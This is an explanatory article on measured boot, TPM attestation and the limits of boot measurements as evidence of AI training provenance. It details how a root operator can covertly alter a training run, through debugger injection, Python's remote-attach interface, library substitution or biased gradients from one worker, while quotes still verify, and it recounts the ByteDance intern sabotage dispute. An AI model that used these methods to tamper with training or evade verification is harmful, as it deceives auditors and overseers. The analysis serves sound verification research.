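# What a Privileged Operator Can Change in AI Training Without Altering Boot Measurements

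## What does measured boot record, and who is the privileged operator?

Measured boot is a start-up procedure in which a computer hashes each piece of its start-up software and records the hash in a security chip before running that piece. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called the file's digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. The security chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), specified in the *TPM 2.0 Library* by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. The standards bodies ISO and IEC approved the specification as an international standard in 2015. Companies mostly use measured boot to secure their own machines. *Attestation Security*, the security guide for the open-source server-checking system Keylime, describes raising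 an alert when a server starts from an external drive and releasing disk encryption keys only to a server that has passed its check.

In some proposals for overseeing AI development, a developer (the prover) would also use the boot measurements of the training servers to support a provenance claim about a model, for instance that a certain program trained it on a certain dataset. A verifier, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator, would check the measurements. How well they support the claim depends on what they cover and on what a privileged operator can do once they are complete. A privileged operator is a person or program with root-level control of the training machine while it runs. Root is the Linux account with unrestricted rights.

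### From power-on to a running kernel

When a server powers on, its processor first runs the motherboard's firmware. The firmware prepares the hardware and loads a bootloader, a small program that finds and starts the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, devices and every running program. With measured boot, each piece of code also measures the next piece and records the result in the TPM before handing over control (Osborn and Challener, 2013).

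The record goes into a platform configuration register, or PCR, a slot inside the TPM with room for a single digest. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing there. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)
```

PCR_old is the value already in the register, and digest is the hash of the component that is about to run. The two bars join those values end to end. H is the hash function, and PCR_new is its output, which replaces the old value. Suppose a register starts at zero, and the firmware and then the bootloader extend it with digests d1 and d2. It ends up holding H(H(0 || d1) || d2). Swapping d1 and d2 or leaving one out gives a different result, so one short value can represent the whole ordered sequence, however long it grows. This works because, with a sound hash function, nobody can find two sequences that produce the same value. Osborn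 and Challener attribute it to an assumption that the hash function is one-to-one, though strictly no function with a fixed-length output can be. Nobody can work backwards from a desired PCR value to an input that would produce it, either. A reboot clears the registers, but the start-up code then runs and measures again.

The firmware records the bootloader's digest before the bootloader runs. A tampered bootloader can then run arbitrary code, but it has no command for removing the recorded digest.

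A typical TPM has 24 PCRs, and by convention each records a particular kind of measurement. The first eight rows below follow TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used open-source firmware. The last two apply to GRUB, the usual Linux bootloader, and follow TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*.

| PCR | What the start-up code records there |
|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's firmware code |
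| 1 | Firmware settings, including the boot order |
| 2 | Third-party drivers, such as those on add-in cards |
| 3 | Configuration of those drivers |
| 4 | The operating system's loader, and each attempt to boot |
| 5 | The disk's partition table and the boot manager's settings |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | The Secure Boot policy and its keys |
| 8 | Commands that GRUB runs, including the kernel's options |
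| 9 | Files that GRUB opens, including the kernel |

TianoCore firmware deliberately does not measure values that change from one boot to the next, such as the clock or fan speed, or values that identify a single machine, such as a serial number. Without this rule, no two boots would produce the same measurements. PCR values therefore identify a software configuration, and two servers with the same configuration can have the same values.

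A PCR value alone doesn't show what was measured, so the start-up code also keeps an event log, which lists everything it measured, in order. *PCR Boot Events*, from the open-source networking project strongSwan, reproduces a quite detailed log from an Ubuntu machine. The log has more than a hundred entries, and a 707-byte entry for PCR 8 holds the text of the boot menu item that GRUB ran, including the exact kernel version and the options GRUB passed to the kernel.

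### The quote, and how a verifier checks it

The log sits in ordinary storage, where other software could edit it. The TPM's signature is what makes the log usable as evidence.

First, the verifier must confirm that the TPM is real. Each TPM has an endorsement key, for which the manufacturer issues a certificate, and an attestation key, which it uses for signing. In TianoCore's procedure, the verifier encrypts a random secret so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and ties that secret to the attestation key. A correct reply shows that a genuine TPM holds both keys, but not which server the TPM is in, because, as Keylime points out, the certificate contains nothing about the surrounding machine. The verifier has to identify the server another way, for example from an inventory or an identity certificate that the server's manufacturer issues.

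Then the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with the current PCR values, and this signed statement is the quote. *Measured Boot and Attestation*, the documentation of the open-source operating system GyroidOS, explains that without the nonce, an attacker could save a quote from when the machine was in good order and send it again later. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, that a matching nonce proves only that the signing happened after the verifier chose the number. The signed values may be much older. For example, if a server has been training for six weeks, a quote it has just signed can cover digests recorded before the training began.

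After receiving the quote, the verifier checks its signature and replays the event log by applying the extend rule to every entry in order and comparing the result with the signed PCR values. If they match, nobody has altered, removed or reordered an entry since the start-up code wrote it. Finally, the verifier compares the entries with reference values, which are the digests it expects from acceptable firmware, bootloaders and kernels. In the documentation for its attestation service, Intel prefers this method to matching raw PCR values, which are fragile. With the log, a verifier can confirm that Secure Boot was on without predicting everything else in PCR 7.

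A verifier can skip that last step, and some do by default. Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* says the system's standard policy, "accept-all", replays the log without examining its contents. A pass under that policy means that the log is intact, even if it lists a kernel nobody has ever reviewed. A reader of a report that "the boot measurements verified" therefore first needs to know which reference values the verifier used and where they came from. Usually a manufacturer or software vendor supplies them, but a developer that builds its own kernel may be the only party able to explain what the kernel's digest represents. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit.

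### Who measures and who signs

A quote depends on two different components. In Keylime's terms, the measuring environment collects the measurements and writes the log, and the certifying environment certifies that it received them. During boot, the firmware and bootloader do the measuring and the TPM does the certifying. The TPM does not inspect the server. Birkholz and colleagues use it as their example of a component that collects nothing itself and depends on another component to supply its values. If faulty firmware hashed one bootloader and then ran another, the TPM would accept the digest, the signature would verify and the log would replay correctly.

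Confidence in the measuring environment therefore has to come from elsewhere. In Keylime's example, it starts with the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, which loads only authentic firmware. The firmware then applies Secure Boot, which refuses to start a bootloader without an approved signature. However, an attacker can install an old bootloader that has a known flaw but a signature that is still valid. Vendors hesitate to revoke signing keys because doing so stops many machines from booting. Keylime advises having the verifier compare the bootloader's hash with a list of current versions. Any such chain starts with a root of trust, a component that nothing measures and for which the verifier has only the manufacturer's assurance.

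The TPM also does not check which program sends it a digest, so any program on the system can extend an existing log. According to Keylime, this is of little use against a boot log, because boot events that appear after boot has ended would make no sense. The concern is greater for a log that keeps growing while the machine runs, such as the one Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) produces by hashing files as programs open them. A forged entry in that log can look exactly like a real one.

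All of this assumes the TPM is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a physical one. A physical TPM is hardware in the server, built to a specification with a certification programme, and its manufacturer's certificate lets a verifier tell it from an imitation. Many training jobs, however, run in virtual machines, several of which can share one physical host controlled by a program called a hypervisor. A virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, which is software supplied by the host's operator. According to Keylime, no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs, and the customer typically has only the cloud provider's word that one behaves to specification. Keylime's designers originally relied on virtual TPMs whose quotes could be traced to a hardware chip, but most hypervisors no longer offer that. Some providers, including Google Cloud, let a customer look up the endorsement key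 of a given machine's virtual TPM. This prevents an outsider from substituting their own TPM but doesn't protect against the provider.

### The parts of a training job

Training starts after boot, as ordinary software on top of the kernel. The training program is usually a set of Python scripts and libraries, with a configuration file for choices such as the learning rate and the mix of data. A launcher starts the program as several worker processes, commonly one for each GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. Each worker reads a batch of examples from storage, often on other machines across a network, and copies the batch into GPU memory. That memory also holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the optimizer's state, a running summary of recent adjustments that shapes the next one. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change, then the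 workers combine their results and update the weights. A long run repeats this cycle a great many times.

The training job periodically saves a checkpoint to storage. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and usually the optimizer's state. Hardware fails regularly in large clusters, and a job that crashes resumes from its latest checkpoint. The model a customer receives is also a checkpoint, often after further processing.

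A provenance claim covers the program that ran, the data it read and the weights it produced. The boot log stops at the kernel beneath them, though it can include some information about the GPU. TianoCore describes a prototype in which the server's firmware requests add-in devices' measurements of their own firmware and records them in PCR 2. For a GPU that supports this, a verifier would learn which firmware the card started with but nothing about the contents of its memory. A large run also spreads over hundreds or thousands of servers, each with its own TPM, so the verifier needs a quote from every server and some reason to believe that those machines did the training.

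### Three kinds of operator

"The administrator" can mean people in different positions. One is a person with root access on the physical or virtual machine that does the training. Root can stop and start the workers, read and change their memory, and replace files on storage. Root can also send digests to the TPM and request quotes from it, as legitimate management software does. If the TPM works properly, root cannot set a PCR to a chosen value or copy out the signing key.

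A virtual machine also has a host administrator, who controls the hypervisor. The host administrator can access the virtual machine's memory without an account inside it, unless the host uses confidential computing, a set of processor features that block this access. The host administrator normally also controls the virtual TPM and therefore the signature on the quote, which root inside the virtual machine does not control. A server that runs its operating system directly on the hardware has no such administrator.

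Physical access is a separate concern because, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, possessing a device makes a number of attacks possible. A verifier may therefore reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust an identical one on somebody else's. They list defences that a highly protected device might need, including resistance to opening the chip, disturbing its power supply or clock, and reading secrets from its power consumption.

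A developer that rents virtual machines holds the first of these positions, and the cloud provider holds the other two. A developer with its own data centre holds all three. In both cases, the developer is the prover and has root where the training happens.

In the Trusted Computing Group's account of attestation for AI, customers own the valuable models and data, a cloud operator owns the machines, and the evidence is meant to reassure the customers about that operator. With a provenance claim, the account in doubt comes from the operator running the workload, and the verifier is an outsider with no login. This operator can carry out a different training run from the declared one without breaking in, using the rights the job already requires.

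Designers of attestation systems have considered untrustworthy owners. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's user or owner must not be able to extract its attestation keys, and one of their use cases is a manufacturer protecting a machine learning model from the customers who run it. Keeping the keys from the owner prevents forged signatures but doesn't limit what else the owner runs on the machine. Keylime's threat model comes closest to the training case because it gives the adversary full control of a server's files and memory, except for the components that measure and certify. Keylime aims to ensure that the verifier reaches the correct result under its policy, but it excludes attacks that exploit information missing from the logs, and the boot log lacks almost all the information about a training run.

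## Why do boot measurements stay the same when the running system changes?

The boot PCRs depend only on the digests that the start-up code sent to the TPM. Programs that run afterwards, their memory and the files they read don't affect the PCRs, so two servers that start the same way keep the same values even if they then run different software. Later software can extend a register again, but running a program doesn't do this automatically, and an operator trying to hide a change has no reason to do it.

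Suppose a developer declares the program and dataset it will use to train a model, and consider two runs on identical servers. Run A goes as declared. In Run B, the operator alters the running program on day 3 so that it also trains the model on undeclared data. To keep the example short, one register holds all the boot measurements, and each hash is an invented four-character value.

| Time | Run A | Run B | PCR in Run A | PCR in Run B |
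|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | TPM clears the register | Same | 0000 | 0000 |
| Boot | Firmware, digest a1f3 | Same | 5d12 | 5d12 |
| Boot | Bootloader, digest 7c20 | Same | e8a7 | e8a7 |
| Boot | Kernel, digest 9be4 | Same | 41c6 | 41c6 |
| Day 1 | Operator starts the declared program | Same | 41c6 | 41c6 |
| Day 3 | Training continues | Operator alters the running program | 41c6 | 41c6 |
| Day 42 | Training ends | Training ends | 41c6 | 41c6 |

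The final extension is H(e8a7 || 9be4) = 41c6, and nothing enters the register after it. On day 42 the verifier asks each server for a quote. Both signatures are valid, both event logs replay to 41c6, and both list the expected kernel. The quotes rule out a run that started with another kernel, but they don't help distinguish Run A from Run B, because each run was certain to produce this evidence. A verifier who gave Run B a 10% chance before seeing the quotes should still give it 10% afterwards.

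### A recent signature on an old measurement

Suppose a verifier sends the nonce 77b0 42 days after the server starts. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register's value, 41c6. The signature is new, but the register has held 41c6 since the server started.

*TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) states that a PCR reflects code and data at the time of measurement, not at the time the TPM signs. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't, and How to Think About It* (Unmitigated Risk, 2026), a post on a security practitioner's blog, therefore overstates what a quote proves about boot measurements when it says that a quote proves the machine's state at the time the TPM generated it, but not five minutes later.

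Requesting quotes more often, even every second, doesn't reveal changes to the running system. A verifier who requests one every day of Run B collects 42 valid quotes, each with a new nonce and signature, but all containing 41c6. Each request makes the TPM sign the value it already holds, without triggering a new hash of the running software. Hashing that software more often could narrow the gap between what was measured and what is running.

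Repeated quotes can reveal a reboot into a different kernel if the server is still running that kernel when the next request arrives. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004), the IBM paper that introduced the Linux system now known as IMA, describes an attack that takes place entirely between two checks. A customer checks a server before and after a transaction, and both checks pass. Between them, someone compromises the server, lets it process the transaction and then reboots it into its original state. The reboot clears the registers, so the second check contains no trace of the compromise.

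The proposed remedy is a TPM counter that can only go up. The firmware increases it at every boot, and a trusted kernel records the current count in the measurement list. If an earlier list matches the beginning of a later one exactly, the server did not reboot in between. This counter would be useful on a training server because a verifier would want to ask about an undeclared reboot. It does not help with Run B, in which the server never reboots.

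### Load-time and run-time integrity

Load-time integrity means software matched its expected digest when the machine loaded it. Run-time integrity means the software stays in an acceptable state while it runs. Measured boot provides evidence of load-time integrity only, and only for the start-up components.

The check-to-use gap is the interval between measuring something and using it, during which it can change. Security researchers call the resulting weakness "time-of-check to time-of-use", or TOCTOU. For a file that a program hashes and then immediately reads, the gap might last a fraction of a second. A kernel stays in use for as long as the machine runs, so in a six-week training run its gap lasts six weeks.

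Sailer and colleagues knew about the gap and tried to narrow it. They assumed that measuring code was enough to describe its behaviour and that the kernel changed only when someone loaded or unloaded a module. They excluded malicious changes that a hardware device writes directly into kernel memory, though their system did measure the code that sets up such transfers. But they did not assume that the administrator was honest. In the section *Measurement Bypass-Protection*, they point out that anyone with root could try to bypass their measurements through lesser-known interfaces, for example by writing to the raw disk underneath the file system or to the kernel's memory.

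When the kernel detects one of these accesses, it deliberately invalidates the evidence by extending the register with a random value, then deleting that value without adding it to the measurement list. A verifier who replays the list can no longer reach the signed value, and nobody can repair the list because nobody has the random value. The server keeps working but fails every check until it reboots. The same thing happens if a process asks to write to a file that another program has measured and still has open. In the reported experiments, only malicious or very unusual behaviour set off these mechanisms.

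This is a sensible design, and it shows that a measurement system can treat root as untrusted. But it covers only the routes its designers thought of, and it relies on the running kernel to detect them. It is also an addition to measured boot. The standard boot sequence finishes before training starts and leaves nothing running that would invalidate the register when the operator accesses kernel memory.

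Four years later, Bratus and colleagues demonstrated the gap on real machines. They loaded and measured a small login program, then used a kernel module to change a single instruction in the copy running in memory. The program then accepted wrong passwords, but the TPM's record still described the original. They did this first on an IBM desktop and later on PCs with a newer version of the TPM. Unloading the module restored the original instruction, so a later measurement of the program would have matched the original. Hashing memory at intervals can therefore miss a change made and reversed between two measurements.

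The experiment required control of the kernel but did not break the TPM. The researchers assumed an attacker would gain that control through a security flaw, and they concluded that any security flaw in the operating system breaks the trust. A privileged operator doesn't need one, at least on a server whose kernel lets root load modules.

The same weakness affects secrets that a TPM releases only when the PCRs hold certain values. Bratus and colleagues give the example of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities online, whose signing key is available only on a correctly booted machine. If someone alters the machine's memory after boot, the PCRs don't change, so the TPM still releases the key. Similarly, a TPM that unlocks a training dataset only for approved boot values would unlock it in both Run A and Run B.

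They proposed changing the processor's memory management unit, the hardware that controls access to memory, so that it would alert the TPM when something tried to alter measured memory. They built a software prototype using the Xen hypervisor. The idea suits code and data that a programmer can mark as fixed, but much of a training job can't be marked that way because the weights change at every step. Sailer and colleagues had a similar problem with a web server's database of orders. Hashing the database is pointless if the verifier cannot predict which values would be acceptable.

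*Limitations*, a chapter of *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers* (Parno, McCune and Perrig, 2011), cautions practitioners that there appear to be significant limits on the guarantees anyone can offer against software and hardware attacks. The limit that matters for Run B is that software is measured only when it loads, so even a flawless TPM would give the same quote.

### Which actions change the boot measurements

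An administrator's action changes the boot PCRs if it alters something that the start-up code measures and the server then reboots. The register numbers below follow TianoCore's conventions and assume that the server uses GRUB.

| Action | Effect on the boot PCRs |
|---|---|
| Install new firmware and reboot | PCR 0 changes |
| Change the boot order and reboot | PCR 1 changes |
| Install a different bootloader and reboot | PCR 4 changes |
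| Change the Secure Boot keys and reboot | PCR 7 changes |
| Change the kernel's start-up options and reboot | PCR 8 changes |
| Install a different kernel and reboot into it | PCR 9 changes |
| Replace the training program or its libraries | None |
| Attach a debugger to a running worker | None |
| Alter the contents of GPU memory | None |
| Substitute a dataset or a checkpoint | None |
| Load a kernel module | None, though a run-time log may record it |
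| Start a new kernel without restarting the firmware | None, unless the old kernel deliberately extends a boot PCR |

The reboot matters in the first six rows. An administrator can copy a new kernel to the disk in the middle of a run, and the PCRs will still correctly reflect the old one until the server restarts. For the training program, its data and its checkpoints, a reboot usually makes no difference, because the start-up code never hashes those files. If a developer built the program into an image that the bootloader loads and measures, the boot log would include the program's digest, but the check-to-use gap would remain once the program was running.

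A changed PCR is not a sign of misconduct either, because routine security updates regularly replace firmware and kernels. If a careful operator updates a server between two runs, the verifier will see different values, but it will see no change from the operator in Run B.

A kernel module is code that joins a running kernel and then has the kernel's full rights. Servers often load their GPU drivers this way, so a verifier can't treat every module as suspicious. The boot log ends before most modules load. In Sailer and colleagues' system, the kernel measures each module as it loads, which required a special step because a module first arrives in memory looking like ordinary data. The kernel adds the module's digest to the run-time list before the module can act, so a malicious module cannot erase the record that it was loaded. The list does not record what the module does afterwards.

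Boot evidence can still help a little with modules. An administrator can configure a kernel to reject any module without an approved signature, and if that setting is among the kernel's start-up options, its text appears in the log for PCR 8. The verifier then needs to know who holds the signing key. If the developer builds its own kernel and signs its own modules, it can still load any module it likes, and the restriction only stops outsiders.

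A harder case is kexec, a Linux feature that lets a running kernel load another and hand control straight to it. Administrators use it to save time, as a large server's firmware can take minutes to start. A kexec restart skips the firmware and bootloader and leaves the TPM's registers as they were, since according to Keylime only a system reboot clears them. The boot PCRs therefore keep the old kernel's digest while the new kernel controls the machine. The old kernel could hash the new one first, much as it would hash a module, but the verifier would then be relying on a run-time record and on the old kernel to make that record accurately.

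A kexec restart can change which kernel is running, the one thing that boot measurements seem to establish. The measurements still correctly show which kernel the server started with, but it may now be running a different one. To confirm which kernel is running, a verifier needs evidence that the kernel forbids such restarts or records them.

### When the verifier lacks the right values

Boot measurements can also be unreliable as a record of start-up. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that on some machines, an attacker with kernel-level control could use flaws in the handling of sleep states to reset the PCRs and fill them with the measurements of a good boot. One of the flaws needed firmware patches from each hardware vendor.

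The verifier may also not know what the correct measurements are. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (Unmitigated Risk, April 2026) states that no public database of known-good TPM measurements exists or ever has. Part of the reason is the number of valid combinations. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial RAM disks (small file systems that the kernel uses while starting) has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations for one server model, or 360 for five models. Some components also start in a different order from one boot to the next, which changes the PCR values even when the software is identical.

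Checking the event log entry by entry avoids most of this multiplication, because a firmware update then changes one entry instead of every combination. The verifier still needs to recognise the entries, however. According to the post, a firmware entry often gives only a memory address and a size beside the digest, Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under a confidentiality agreement, and Dell records configuration data in PCR 6 in a format it has not documented. The labels that describe events are outside the hash, so someone could alter a label without making the replay fail. A verifier should therefore rely on the digests and treat the labels with some caution.

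The post cites RFC 9683, an internet standards document on checking network devices that contain TPMs, which requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values. Server manufacturers don't have to comply, and the post says most don't. It offers no survey to support "most", and its fleet is an invented example, but the author has built reference databases for real deployments and describes running into this problem more than once.

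Organisations get the missing reference values by recording the measurements of machines they believe to be in good order. This is laborious but reasonable for a company checking its own servers. It works less well for an outside verifier of a training run, because those machines may belong to the developer whose claim is being checked. Some organisations sign a list of acceptable values and accept any machine that matches it, which makes updates easier but requires trusting whoever holds the signing key. If the developer holds the key, a matching quote shows that the server booted something the developer approved. To avoid relying on the developer's values, the verifier would have to obtain values from the hardware and software vendors, or build the kernel from reviewed source code and compute the digest itself.

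## What can an administrator change in a running training process?

In Run B, the operator altered the training program on day 3 without stopping it. This is possible because the processor runs a copy of the program's code, which the operating system loads into memory when the program starts. That copy, together with its data and open files, is called a process. Changing a process doesn't change the program's files, and changing a file usually doesn't affect a process that has already loaded it.

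Root can alter a process directly, change what it loads the next time it starts, or change the kernel it runs on. None of these affects the boot PCRs. A verifier who compares file digests can detect only the alterations that change or add a file, and not all of them do.

### Debuggers and direct writes to memory

A debugger is a tool for examining a running program, usually to find a fault. With the kernel's permission, it can pause another process, read and change its memory, and let it continue. Root normally has this permission. Linux can restrict debuggers, but a developer decides whether to apply those restrictions on its own server.

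A debugger can also make a process run code that was never part of its program. *PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024), a design document for Python, describes how the common debugger GDB does this. GDB writes new instructions into the process's memory, has the processor run them, and then restores the earlier state so that the program continues from where it stopped.

This is risky with Python programs, which most training programs are. The new code can start at any moment, and if it starts while Python is allocating memory or clearing out unused data, it may crash the process or make it hang. In a large cluster, however, an unexplained crash would not look very unusual.

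Linux also lets a permitted process write to another's memory without running new code there. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Galindo Salgado noticed that profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, were reading other processes' memory without stopping them, and he then found a matching system call for writing. For example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, is a single number in memory. Changing it from 0.0003 to 0.0006 doubles the size of each update until the program next sets the rate itself. Finding the right place in memory takes some knowledge of the program, which the developer who wrote it is likely to have.

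Neither method changes a file, so the training script, its libraries and the Python interpreter (the program that executes Python code) all keep the same digests. A run-time log like IMA's might record that someone started a debugger, but it would not record what the debugger changed.

### Python's interface for running outside code

Python 3.14 includes a safer way to run code inside another Python process. *PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado et al.) proposed it so that developers could investigate a live service without restarting it.

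An outside tool writes the file path of a Python script into the target process's memory and sets a flag. The interpreter already pauses regularly to check for events such as operating system signals, at points where its internal data is consistent. At the next check, it detects the flag and runs the script inside the process. The script may be delayed if the process is running compiled code that holds the interpreter's lock, as can happen during a training step.

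The script has the same access as the training program. Python lets running code replace a function by assigning a new one to its name, so a short script could replace the loss function for the rest of the run. The training program's files would still contain the original function and have the expected digest.

On Linux, using the interface usually requires root or the right to trace other processes. According to Python's official documentation, *Remote debugging attachment protocol*, a tool running inside a container may need to be granted that right separately. A container packages a program with its libraries and runs on the host's kernel.

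The interface has some safeguards. The interpreter raises an audit event before it runs the script, so monitoring code can record the event or block the script. Anyone who starts a Python process can switch the interface off with a setting, and a software distributor can leave it out. Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that the interface creates no new security concern, because using it requires already being able to write to the process's memory and run code on the machine. In the forum discussion of *PEP 768*, one participant objected that this argument only covers preventing a break-in, and asked how the design would avoid making an existing break-in worse.

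Galindo Salgado and colleagues are right that the interface gives root no fundamentally new power over a training job. It mainly makes code injection more dependable, because the injected code is much less likely to crash the job. The safeguards are less useful for protecting evidence about training, because the operator decides whether to install audit monitoring and where its records go. Switching the interface off doesn't prevent injection either, because ordinary debuggers still work.

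### Libraries, settings and the kernel

Training programs rely on a lot of code that their developers did not write. Many use PyTorch, an open-source library that calculates gradients, updates weights and coordinates the workers. An operator can change the training by editing PyTorch without changing the declared training script. The edited code takes effect when the process next loads it, which in a long training run may be when it restarts after a hardware failure.

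Replacing a library file changes its digest, so this method is easier to detect than a write to memory if someone checks the right file at the right time. The operator could also leave the original file in place and have the program load a different copy. Programs search a list of locations for libraries, and settings outside the program control the order. A verifier who hashed the original file would get the expected digest even though the process never used that file.

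A configuration file's digest does not prove which settings a run used. A training program may, for example, read its learning rate from the file but let a value supplied at launch override it. The digest then stays the same even though the run uses a different learning rate.

A run-time file log can help with libraries, but Python code needs special treatment. *Measurement Bypass-Protection* describes a design in which the kernel measures compiled libraries when a program maps them into memory, while applications have to request some other measurements themselves. Linux also prevents changes to files that a process has mapped into memory, but not to scripts and configuration files, which programs read without mapping. The most important files in a training job are often scripts and configurations, so a verifier needs to know which kinds of file the log covers.

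An operator can also make changes through the kernel, which handles every file a process reads and every message it sends. The kernel can change the process's memory without attaching a debugger. For example, a kernel module could return one version of a file to the training program and another to a program that computes digests.

| Change to the training process | Digests of the declared files | Boot PCRs | Where a trace might appear |
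|---|---|---|---|
| Code added with a debugger | Same | Same | Run-time log, as the start of the debugger |
| Direct write to memory | Same | Same | System monitoring, if the operator runs it |
| Script run through Python's interface | Same | Same | Audit event, or the script's digest in a run-time log |
| Library file replaced | The library's digest changes | Same | Run-time log, or a check of the file |
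| Different copy of a library loaded | Same | Same | Run-time log, as an unexpected file |
| Setting overridden at launch | Same | Same | The launcher's records, if it keeps any |
| Kernel module added | Same | Same | Run-time log, as the module's digest |

### Effects on the model

At each step, a training program calculates a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the current examples. It then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers with one entry per weight, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, the program moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

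```
w_new = w_old − ηg
```

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. Changing η changes the length of every step. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, but a moderate change may produce a different model that works about as well.

Changing the loss function has a more specific effect because it changes what the model learns to do. Suppose the operator adds a second term that rewards the model for recommending a particular company's products. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the second term adds its own vector to g at every step. The developer could still show an auditor the declared program and dataset with the right digests, but the model would also have learned something that neither contains.

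The random seed is the starting value for the program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Changing it usually gives a model of similar quality with different weights, so someone who repeated the run with the declared seed would not get the same result.

In distributed training, the seed can also affect which examples the model sees. Workers commonly divide a dataset by shuffling the whole list with a shared seed and then each taking a different part. Because they all produce the same order, each example goes to exactly one worker. If N workers shuffle independently, the chance that no worker picks a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. The model would then miss more than a third of the dataset on each pass and see some other examples more than once, even though no one changed the data.

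An operator can also directly change the gradients or the metrics that the program logs. Training logs usually include the loss, the learning rate and the gradient's overall size, and engineers use them to judge whether training is going well. But the process that trains the model also reports these numbers, so altered code can use one learning rate and log another. A smooth loss curve that agrees with the declared settings is therefore not independent evidence that the program used those settings.

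### One altered worker among 512

The simplest way to split a training run among workers is to give each one a full copy of the model. The workers average their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps their copies identical.

Suppose there are N workers and one of them adds a vector d to its gradient before the averaging. The sum of the gradients grows by d, so the average moves by d/N. With plain SGD, the change to the weights at that step is:

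```
−ηd/N
```

If N = 512, η = 0.1, and d adds 2.56 to the gradient for one weight, the average for that weight rises by 2.56/512 = 0.005. The update then lowers the weight by an extra 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005. The operator can repeat this small change at every step. Over 10,000 steps, the extra changes lower the weight by 5 in total if nothing counteracts them.

In practice, the other 511 gradients often begin to push the weight back as it moves away from the value that suits the declared data. The altered worker has more lasting influence where the declared loss is nearly flat, so that the weights can change without making the model noticeably worse at its declared task.

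The formula also covers undeclared data. If one worker sends a gradient h from undeclared examples instead of its true gradient g, then d = h − g. With equal shares, those examples make up 1/512 of the training, or about 0.2%. Servers often have eight GPUs with one worker each, so an operator who alters a whole server usually controls eight of the 512 workers. If all eight add d, the average moves by 8d/512, or d/64.

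A larger d has a larger effect, up to a point. Many training programs clip the averaged gradient, which means that they shrink it to a maximum length c whenever it is longer than that. An SGD step can then be no longer than ηc. Two steps of that length in opposite directions differ by 2ηc, and clipping never moves two vectors further apart, so the altered worker can change a single step by at most:

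```
η × min(‖d‖/N, 2c)
```

‖d‖ is the length of d. For example, suppose c = 1 and the model has a single weight, whose unaltered average gradient is 0.8. One worker adds −5,120, which lowers the average by 10, to −9.2. Without clipping, the weight would rise by 9.2η. Clipping shortens the gradient to −1, so the weight rises by only η. In the unaltered run it would have fallen by 0.8η, so the alteration changes the step by 1.8η, just under the limit of 2η.

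Clipping limits the size of the step here, but one worker out of 512 has still reversed the step's direction. A smaller addition might not trigger clipping. Clipping each worker's gradient before averaging would restrict a single worker much more, but the altered worker would have to clip its own gradient.

The SGD formula doesn't carry over exactly to Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If the other workers' gradients for some weight are close to zero, Adam can turn a tiny but steady addition into a step of nearly full size.

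In all these cases, the altered gradient reaches every copy of the model through the average. The copies stay identical, so comparing them does not detect the change. A change made after the averaging, such as a different learning rate on one worker, would at first affect only that worker's copy, and a comparison would detect it. But gradients computed from that copy would still enter the shared average. The job might also save that copy, since one worker often writes the checkpoint for all of them.

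A verifier therefore has to check every server. The 512 workers run on 64 servers, eight on each, and even if 63 servers were proven to have run exactly the declared program, the last one could still have influenced the whole model. Boot quotes from all 64 servers wouldn't prove that any of them ran exactly the declared program.

### The ByteDance case

A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, involves alleged changes of this kind. In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern on its commercial technology team. That October, it said publicly that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. It added that its online services were unaffected and that online claims of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). According to an internal notice from November, described in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*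 (2026), the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources and attacked a research project's training in June and July 2024 by writing and altering code.

ByteDance sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. TechNode (2024) later reported that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court found a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, but rejected its 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that the intern also had to forfeit his wages. The intern says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus part of the company's legal costs, so the award and the forfeited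 wages may overlap. The judgment is not public.

The technical facts remain in dispute. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares the competing accounts. The intern said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources. He admitted his response was wrong but denied "poisoning" any model or touching anyone else's experiments.

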